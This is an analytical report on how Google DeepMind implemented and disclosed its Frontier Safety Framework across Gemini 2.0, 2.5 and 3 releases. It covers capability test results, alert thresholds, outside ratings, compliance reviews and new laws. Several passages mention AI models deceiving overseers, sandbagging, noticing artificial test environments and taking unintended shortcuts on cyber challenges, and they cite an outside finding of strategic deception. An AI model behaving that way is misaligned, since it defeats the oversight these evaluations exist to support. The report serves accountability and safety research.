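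The experimental label did little to limit who could use the model. By mid-April, Google was making it widely available to American college students (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). British lawmakers later asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

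Google DeepMind published the first edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Like the Gemini 2.0 Flash card published the day before, it had one entry on Framework evaluations and no results. The company listed those evaluations among activities "held prior to release" and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Two weeks earlier, a company spokesperson had told Fortune that the model underwent development and assurance evaluations before release, but had not mentioned the Framework.

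Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them, or that it might have finished them but decided to hold back the results until all users had the model. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family", because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly.

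### The first published results

Google DeepMind added a long section of Framework results to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*. The 9 May edition corrects results from an earlier edition, so the first set must have appeared between 16 April and 9 May. The company also dropped the promise of a separate report, presumably because it had put the results in the card.

The technical report that followed in the summer, *Gemini 2.5*, covers later versions of the model. Its verdicts follow version 2.0's levels, including two for instrumental reasoning, which concern a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it:

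| Capability level | Test | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions | Detailed knowledge, but gaps at the key bottleneck stages | No |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Older capture-the-flag challenges | 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium, 1 of 13 hard | No |
| Cyber uplift 1 | 48 challenges on key attack skills | 7 of 8 easy, 14 of 28 medium, 6 of 12 hard | Yes |
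| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks | Best solutions at 50% to 125% of the best experts' scores | No |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | No dedicated test | "Likely no", inferred from the row above | No separate result |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 | Stealth and situational awareness challenges | 2 of 5 and 2 of 11 | No |

The company concluded that the model reached none of the levels. These results still leave a gap in machine learning research. RE-Bench has seven tasks, and staff ran five of them because the other two need internet access. They put each score on a linear scale where a poor starting solution gets 0 and a good human-written one gets 1. In the May card, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73 on this scale.

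*Gemini 2.5* discloses that the alert threshold for full automation is an average score higher than that of human experts. The tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so the company expected AI to match people on them unusually early. The threshold is sensible for detecting a model that could do all of AI research, but poor for detecting one that merely speeds research up. The company reasoned that a model below the threshold probably couldn't speed research up either. However, a model exactly as good as the experts would not trigger the alert, and a laboratory running thousands of copies of it might get a great deal of help.

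The conclusion was probably right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose typical attempts were much worse than the experts'. But version 1.0 of the framework also had a level for speeding up research, and full implementation included a test for it. In the summer of 2025, the company wrote that it did "not yet have dedicated evaluations" for that level.

### The first alert

The alert for cyber uplift level 1 is the first that Google is known to have announced. At this level, a model would cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google DeepMind thought that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach this level "in the next few months".

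The benchmark behind the alert is the one Rodriguez and colleagues published in March, without its two trivial challenges. Later documents allow a comparison over time:

| Model | Results published | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash experimental | March 2025 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 Pro, version of 25 March | By May 2025 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 Pro, version of 6 May | May 2025 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
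| 2.5 Pro, June version | Summer 2025 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 11 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) confirms that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach this threshold. If the threshold is a simple count of solved challenges, it must be between 11 and 21, because Flash solved 10 and the first version of 2.5 Pro solved 21. It may not be a simple count, since cybersecurity experts also review the results.

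The comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and staff gave newer models more attempts. A model with a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each try will solve it at least once 26% of the time with 10 attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and 78% of the time with 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro got between 10 and 30 attempts per challenge, while Gemini 3 Pro got 75, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). (Deep Think also faced slightly harder versions of a few challenges.) Staff had therefore put less effort into finding challenges that Gemini 2.0 could solve only rarely, and rare successes matter most for an early warning.

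Under the response plan, staff would test models' cyber abilities more often and the company would speed up its work on mitigations. Staff soon repeated some of the cyber tests on the 6 May version and concluded that it was below the critical level. Evidence of the mitigation work took longer to appear. According to the summer report, the company was still "putting in place" its plan, and on 1 August it wrote that it had deployed mitigations.

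That was more than four months after the experimental release. The mitigations may have been working for some time before Google mentioned them, but the delay is uncomfortably long given Google's warning that a model might reach the critical level within a few months. Google kept the model available throughout. Version 2.0 of the framework allowed this, and version 1.0 probably would have too, because extra tests were one of its alternatives to a pause.

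Google DeepMind gave no date for the alert, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it came before the public got access to the model. In the May card, the company wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. The safety buffer is meant to provide that confidence, so Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests, as Bankston suspected, and still have followed the Framework. The May card also omits the phrase "prior to release" from its description of the testing. This could be ordinary editing, but it removes the only statement in the April card that contradicted Bankston.

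### Traces of tests on Gemini 2.0

The statement about confidence also helps to date the tests, which could hardly have reassured anyone about Gemini 2.5 unless staff ran them before its release on 25 March. If the company's account is accurate, the main uncertainty is whether staff tested Gemini 2.0 before the implementation claim on 4 February or in the seven weeks between the claim and the release.

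A remark about deceptive alignment in the card makes it less likely that the account is a rationalisation, written in April by someone who had run Gemini 2.0 through the tests only to draw a comparison chart. Google DeepMind explained that it had "significantly improved" the tests for stealth and situational awareness since evaluating Gemini 2.0, so the results were not comparable. Staff making a chart would have run the older model on the new tests. They evidently had results from an older set, which means they had tested Gemini 2.0, revised the tests and then tested Gemini 2.5.

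The cyber results also suggest that staff tested Gemini 2.0 Pro in an earlier round, with an incomplete set of challenges. Staff omitted five of the new benchmark's challenges for this model and warned that its scores were not directly comparable. They would probably have run all the challenges if they had tested the model specially for the comparison, though technical problems could also explain the omission.

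The evidence on biology is weaker. Staff gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks as previous models, and found that many of its more worrying answers had already been "accessible" in Gemini 2.0 with one or several prompts. The company left chemistry to its outside testers.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that independent groups also tested "early versions" of 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. The early version of 2.5 Pro was the one of 6 May, which the public already had, and the groups may likewise have received 2.0 Pro only after its experimental launch on 5 February. The programme covers the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, so the groups did not test any Flash models under it, including the main Gemini 2.0 model that Google made generally available.

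In its discussion of RE-Bench, a benchmark for machine learning research, the company compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but doesn't mention Gemini 2.0. METR's researchers published RE-Bench in November 2024, so Google had less than three months to use it before claiming to have implemented the framework.

On the whole, the comparisons support what Google DeepMind said in February about evaluating Gemini 2.0. They also suggest that none of its models had set off an alert by then. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to set off the cyber alert, and the first CBRN alert came later. On the company's own evidence, the steps that apply only after an alert had not yet been needed.

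### The first safety case

Google DeepMind reported in a model card of 1 August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several possible answers in parallel, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The company said it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside had tried to use the model to plan attacks, and they estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches at some stages.

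Google released the model anyway, with extra protections:

- measures in the model and the surrounding system to block dangerous answers
- automated monitoring of use, with human experts reviewing suspicious cases
- limits on abusive accounts, including closure
- red teams trying to get past the safeguards

Staff wrote an internal safety case based on these measures and the red teams' results, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. The company also said its security already matched RAND level 2, the level that version 2.0 of the framework recommended for this capability, but did not say when it had reached that level.

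This was the fullest public example of the conditional steps so far, and the company largely followed version 2.0. To its credit, it treated doubt about the critical level as a reason to act. It hasn't published the safety case, so outsiders can't judge whether its argument is sound.

The good handling of Deep Think gives less support to the claim of February 2025, because it doesn't show that the same process existed then. That month, Shah listed a sketch of a misuse safety case among the things he hoped his team would accomplish by the end of the year. By August, staff had written one for a real model. This was quick, but it means the company built an important part of its response process after the target date.

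By November the company had decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level after all. It had also published version 3.0 of the Framework, which defines the CBRN level by the extra harm a model would be expected to cause. Version 2.0 had defined it by how much the model helped. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro set off no CBRN alert, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. Google DeepMind called the new Framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may be true, since a model can answer biology questions well without making an attack more likely. The change also makes it difficult to compare the two models' alerts, or to apply the 2025 thresholds to Gemini 2.0.

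### Fuller reports since November 2025

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* is a separate 25-page document. For each area of risk, Google DeepMind described how harm might occur, what staff tested, what they found and whether outside testers agreed. The section on harmful manipulation, a risk that version 3.0 of the framework covers, includes an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and others read flashcards with the usual arguments. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

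Staff also read the test transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly. They found none, although the model sometimes showed that it recognized that its environment was artificial. In two of the eleven hard cyber challenges it solved, the model used an unintended shortcut. The company still counted them as solved because its experts thought the model could have solved them without the shortcut. Google also published a report from outside testers of a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

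In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro again crossed the alert threshold. To show that the model was still below the critical level, the company tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it solved none from start to finish. This is the more precise test that version 1.0 of the framework offered as an alternative to pausing. Staff had started work on the new challenges because they expected the old ones to become inadequate, and a multi-stage attack is closer to the real danger than a single exercise. Much still depends on what the company will do when a model solves some of the 13.

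Even the report on Gemini 3 Pro leaves out some of what an outsider would need to check the original plan:

| Item | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each capability level | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test scores | Cyber benchmark for Flash, then comparisons published with 2.5 | All four fields | All fields |
| Whether an alert went off | Only by inference from later documents | Yes | Yes |
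| Value of the alert threshold | No | Described for machine learning, without a number | No number |
| Dates of test rounds | No | No, only model versions | No, only model versions |
| Outside testing | Mentioned for 2.0 Pro | Findings by field, without the testers' names | Findings by field, mostly without the testers' names |
| Response to an alert | None reported | Short outline | Description of the mitigations |

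The most useful missing information about Gemini 2.0 is whether the models reached each critical capability level. A finding for 2.0 Pro in February 2025 would have settled much of the argument about Flash and Flash-Lite too, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro later covered Gemini 3 Flash.

Version 3.0 also helped to fix the problem of experimental releases. Google DeepMind now ties a round of early warning tests to the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and tests later versions if they are materially more capable. Under that rule, the experimental label would not have been a reason to delay testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rule covers only testing, so a company could follow it and still publish late.

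Reporting has continued in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents. Google DeepMind's index of model cards now lists Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026. In July, Helen King told Axios that no critical capability level had yet been reached, and that Google "would not be launching" a model at such a level without appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Her statement is firmer than version 2.0 of the framework, under which a response plan "may" include a pause.

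The framework's text has become less clear about how the process is governed. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds tracked capability levels, which prompt an assessment at a lower degree of harm than the critical levels do. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the new levels but complained that the new governance section doesn't identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Reports on individual models provide some of this information. The Deep Think card names the council that reviewed the safety case, but the Gemini 3 Pro report refers only to Google's "internal decision making processes".

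### How much of this existed in February?

The full set of results in May 2025 does little to show whether the company had finished its testing process by 4 February or was still finishing it in April. Twelve weeks is enough time to run existing tests, adopt a public benchmark such as RE-Bench and write up the results. It is probably too short to do everything from scratch, because the cyber benchmark alone must have taken months to build.

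Evidence that Google implemented the framework varies between fields. Google had older tests for autonomous hacking and biology, and limited evidence in later documents suggests that staff used versions of them on Gemini 2.0. Google had also begun testing for deceptive alignment, although version 1.0 of the framework did not require it.

In the May card, the company explained that its older capture-the-flag challenges could not rule out cyber uplift in attacks with human involvement, since a model might still speed up the attackers at stages the challenges didn't cover. Version 1.0 had a similar level, for helping amateurs carry out severe attacks. By the company's later reasoning, it lacked a suitable published test for that level until the new benchmark was ready, around the target date. In 2024 it may have relied on a rougher argument, that a model struggling with student exercises wouldn't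 be much help to anyone planning a major attack. That argument was plausible for Gemini 1.5 but had become doubtful by Gemini 2.5.

The hardest date to establish is when staff set the alert thresholds. In version 2.0 of the framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will define" them. In May, it wrote that staff had set them "significantly below" the critical levels. Either the February wording was already out of date when it was published, or staff set at least some of the thresholds between February and May, when they may already have seen how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed.

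## Whether outsiders can check

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework, Google promised to tell the public how it was implementing its safety measures. The promise was part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on behalf of 16 companies. A detailed account would have included when staff set the alert thresholds and when they ran each round of tests. Google has not published that information, and no outsider is known to have examined it.

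### What Google promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind already had one, so it could have met this deadline without doing anything more, although it released version 2.0 the week before the summit. The deadline is easy to confuse with Google DeepMind's own target, which also fell in early 2025, but a company could meet the Paris deadline by publishing a framework, while Google DeepMind aimed to have implemented its framework by then.

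The transparency promise is more useful for checking the target. It covers how a company assesses risks, sets thresholds, monitors how close its models are to them, and assigns people and resources to the work. The exception for dangerous or commercially sensitive information is fairly broad, but even where it applies, companies are supposed to share more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. A home government is that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. Google signed for the whole company, so its home government is presumably the US government, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

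The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. Someone checking the early-2025 target would want to know about adherence, but a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsider checks its adherence. When Google DeepMind published version 2.0, it did not say whether any outsider had checked how it followed version 1.0.

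The companies also expected their approaches to change as the science developed, and promised to be open about such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed the testing intervals from the Framework and gave no reason. These intervals were the only numbers in version 1.0 that specified when a test was due, so it seems weak to argue, as Google could, that they were a technical detail and not part of its "approach". This seems to be Google's clearest failure to keep a Seoul promise that bears on the target.

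The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalties. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, that had still not published a framework. Since companies could miss the only deadline that anyone could check online, the vaguer promise of transparency was never likely to make Google disclose much.

### The lawmakers' letter

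The most prominent attempt to hold Google to its Seoul promises was an open letter to Demis Hassabis on 29 August 2025, in which members of the British Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. Press reports put the number of signatories at 60, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

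The lawmakers objected that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report, and that the model card it published later contained almost nothing about outside testing. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, since anyone on the internet could use the model. They also complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part in the testing. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google gave the institute earlier generations of Gemini but would not answer the question about 2.5 Pro.

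They made three demands:

- Google DeepMind should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing and give the exact dates of their tests.

A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, help check the safety of its models and had done so for Gemini 2.5. The company also told TIME that it was meeting the Seoul commitments, and confirmed that it had not given the institute access before the release.

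Whether Google broke its word depends on how literally one reads the commitments. They set no date for publishing results, and companies need only consider outside testing before release "as appropriate". Read literally, a report published months late can still count as public transparency. But a reader in Seoul would hardly have expected the public to get the model weeks before the results, so the lawmakers had good reason to complain. Google's reply also weakened its case for secrecy. If it could safely confirm in August that the institute had tested the model, it is hard to see what harm the same answer would have done in April.

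The letter is of limited use for checking whether the company met the early-2025 target. The lawmakers were concerned with a model released seven weeks after the company said it had implemented the Framework, and they did not ask about version 1.0. Their third demand comes closest to the missing information, but it covers tests by outsiders, while the testing schedule in version 1.0 applied to the company's own tests.

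The same limit applies to the AI Security Institute. Even if it received a version of Gemini 2.0 in January 2025 and found it harmless, it wouldn't know whether Google's staff had run tests in November, or what score would have set off an alert. To learn that, it would have to ask for Google's records, which it doesn't need for testing a model.

### What the outside ratings measured

Several groups compare or grade companies' safety frameworks. Most of these groups assess what a company has written, though their results are sometimes quoted as if they showed how safely it behaves.

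METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) was among the first comparisons, and it covered version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. METR sorted excerpts from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks by topic but did not score them. By December 2025, METR's updated comparison covered twelve companies and nine elements, such as capability thresholds, testing frequency and accountability. Google DeepMind's framework had all nine, but this is a low bar because METR counted even loosely worded elements as present. Under accountability, for example, it quoted a passage in which Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

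Other companies do include testing schedules in their published frameworks. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. This closely resembles the schedule Google DeepMind dropped in February 2025. Microsoft promises a basic assessment at least every six months. Naver is not under the same pressure as Google DeepMind to release the world's best model, and both companies may not keep to their schedules. But an outsider with a list of test dates could check whether they did.

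*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. It included sample grades only to illustrate the method.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed grading so far. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Firm promises earned more credit than phrases like "we may consider".

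Google DeepMind scored 20%, fifth of the twelve companies and slightly above the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%. The scale is meant to be hard, and a company that copied the best provision from every competitor would still get only 54%. Google DeepMind did relatively well on the range of risks it covers. It did worst on governance, scoring 12% against a median of 20%. It got 10% on outside audits because it mentions possible outside expertise but does not promise an independent audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

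Stelling and colleagues also compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Framework, and some of the changes make checking harder. The company named three councils that might approve a response plan in version 2.0, but refers only to an "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0, so an outside reviewer would no longer know from the text whose minutes to request. For one of the machine learning levels, it also replaced an example of substantial acceleration, twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, with a comparison to "historical rates".

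These scores are weak evidence of what companies do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could score badly because its document is vague, even if its procedures are excellent, or score well on promises it ignores. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results, and they conclude that outsiders can't tell whether a company's practice matches its document without independent audits. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

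The decision to leave out model cards and research papers, which an earlier SaferAI rating had included, makes sense because a paper may describe an experiment that the company later abandoned. That could also be true of Google DeepMind's papers.

Two broader ratings do cover such material. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has 33 indicators in six areas, and AI Lab Watch also covers more than the frameworks. Google DeepMind compares better with its rivals on these two ratings. AI Lab Watch gives it 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The difference makes sense, because Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research but has a loosely worded framework.

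| Assessment | What it examines | Google DeepMind's result | Use for checking the early-2025 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's comparison | Text of the frameworks | All nine elements present in December 2025 | Shows what the company said it would do |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the frameworks | 20%, fifth of twelve | Shows which promises are too vague to check |
| AI Safety Index | Frameworks, disclosures and other public signs of safety work | Ahead of Meta | Could reflect missing reports, but not unpublished test dates |
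| AI Lab Watch | Frameworks and wider safety practices | 20%, against 5% for Meta | Similar |

Neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues set out to check whether Google DeepMind had implemented version 1.0 by early 2025. The company could in principle have lost marks in the broader ratings for saying so little about it, but those ratings could not have confirmed that it met the target. Its own statement is almost the only public evidence, and a rating based on that statement would add no further evidence.

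### When a company reports its own lapses

Anthropic gave a more useful account in October 2024, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy after a year and reported that it had not always met the full letter of the old version. For instance, staff had finished one set of tests three days late, and in some tests they might have got slightly better performance out of the model with standard techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

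The delay was trivial, but outsiders learned from its disclosure that there was a schedule, that somebody compared the test dates with it, and that the company was willing to report a miss. The remark about technique gave other researchers something specific to criticise. Google DeepMind could have published a comparable statement that was just as short, saying, for example, that staff ran two full rounds of tests between May 2024 and February 2025, that one was late, and that they still had no test for one of the machine learning levels.

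In the same revision, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, which made the rule it had broken easier to follow. But it published the new interval, so outsiders could see that the rule was looser and argue about whether that was wise. Readers of Google DeepMind's document had to compare two versions to notice that the interval was gone.

A company that reports its own lapses can leave out the worst ones. Anthropic's policy, in the late 2025 version quoted by METR, included measures meant to address this. Staff could report possible breaches anonymously, the company would periodically publish information about those reports, and about once a year it would pay an outside reviewer to check whether it had followed the main procedures.

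### What a compliance review could settle

An outside compliance review seems the most promising way to check whether Google DeepMind met its target. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes this kind of review, which checks whether a company did what its framework says, from a review of whether the framework is any good. A compliance reviewer might think Google DeepMind's thresholds far too high and still find that staff had set them on time.

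The paper sorts the evidence a reviewer could ask for into four levels of access. Applied to version 1.0, each would answer different questions:

| Level of access | Examples | What it could show about early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Who was responsible for the Framework, and whether senior staff discussed the target |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | When staff set each threshold, and whether the results reached the people who approved releases |
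| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, observation of the work | Whether people followed the written process, and why the testing intervals disappeared |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | When each round ran, on which version of a model, and how hard the testers tried |

In the paper's cheapest option, an accounting firm reads structural documents and the company announces only that a review took place. This would be nearly useless here, since organisation charts don't contain test dates. In the next option, a firm with expertise in testing AI joins the review, which also covers procedural documents and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. That would probably settle most of the question of whether Google DeepMind kept its pledge. A reviewer who also had the logs could confirm that nobody had written the documents afterwards.

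The reviewer would first have to turn the text into statements that are either true or false. One example is "Staff completed a round of tests for cyber autonomy level 1 by 17 August 2024", which would apply if the company was fine-tuning a model continuously from the day it published version 1.0. With seven capability levels and two rounds, there would be 14 such statements for each model in continuous development, and a few more about when staff set the thresholds. The paper suggests that reviewers test a random sample, but there would be few enough statements here to check them all.

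No reviewer could check certain other parts of version 1.0. The paper cites Google DeepMind's statement that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially" as one example of a promise too vague to measure. The entries for security and deployment protections on the checklist of what full implementation would have required are also too vague, because the company had not said which protections went with which capability. A reviewer would have to report that compliance with these parts could not be determined, which would still be useful because it would separate the parts the company had failed to carry out from the parts it had never defined.

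Cost is one objection to such reviews. The paper gives no prices, but fees rise with the hours a reviewer spends, and managers, lawyers and engineers all lose time. The paper discusses cost mainly as a problem for smaller companies. Google can afford an auditor, but its records are probably scattered across many teams, which would make the review slower than at a company with one product.

Security is a more serious concern, because a reviewer might learn how a company protects its model weights or when it plans to release its next model. The paper cites Benaroch's count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Banks and defence contractors face the same danger and still use auditors,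 but they limit what each person can see, record every file a reviewer opens, and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an outside review of whether Google met its early-2025 target. The reviewer would need dates, thresholds and approvals, but not the model weights, and could check that a biology test existed without taking copies of the questions. Google could also keep the detailed report private and publish only the result.

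Choosing the reviewer might be harder. Accounting firms know how to run a review but have little experience of advanced AI, while testing organisations know advanced AI but have little experience of running reviews. METR and Apollo Research, which the paper names as possible reviewers, both gave Google DeepMind input on version 2.0 of the framework. That doesn't disqualify them from examining how the company followed version 1.0, but a sceptic would raise it. Mandiant, also on the paper's list, could not be the reviewer because it belongs to Google.

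The review could also get the answer wrong. A firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything, and company lawyers may worry that a written finding will be used in a lawsuit. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protections would help employees speak up. The lawyers' worry is harder to remove because it is partly justified.

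Nobody outside the company appears to have reviewed whether Google DeepMind met its early-2025 target for implementing its Frontier Safety Framework. The AGI Safety Council reviews the Framework's implementation, but it is part of the company.

### Laws that came later

Governments have since turned parts of these voluntary arrangements into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Google almost certainly falls under the law, given its size and the scale of its models.

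If the law had applied to a Gemini 2.0 release, a card with one line about the Framework and no results would not have met its reporting requirement. But Google could have complied without publishing its alert thresholds or test dates, so outsiders still could not have checked the schedule.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. That is a tiny sum for Google, although a public finding would be embarrassing. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vaguer frameworks. A developer that promises to test every three months breaks its framework if it is a day late, but a violation would be hard to prove if the developer had only said it intends to test "regularly".

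The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a regulator more to look at. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google has signed. Signatories must give their framework to the European Commission's AI Office and carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. For their most capable models, they must also send the office an updated report at least every six months. This schedule resembles the fixed one that Google DeepMind removed from its own framework, but the reports go to officials and the public may never see them.

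Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, which is more than any journalist, lawmaker or rating organisation could do in 2025. The Commission could ask Google for the kind of dated test record that is missing for Gemini 2.0.

Neither law makes it an offence to have missed a test in 2024. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026, both after the target date. California's law requires a company to comply with its current framework, and Google DeepMind had replaced version 1.0 long before the law took effect. Some developers pledged in 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators can watch this year's tests, but they can learn about the 2024 tests only from old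 records and from staff who remember them.
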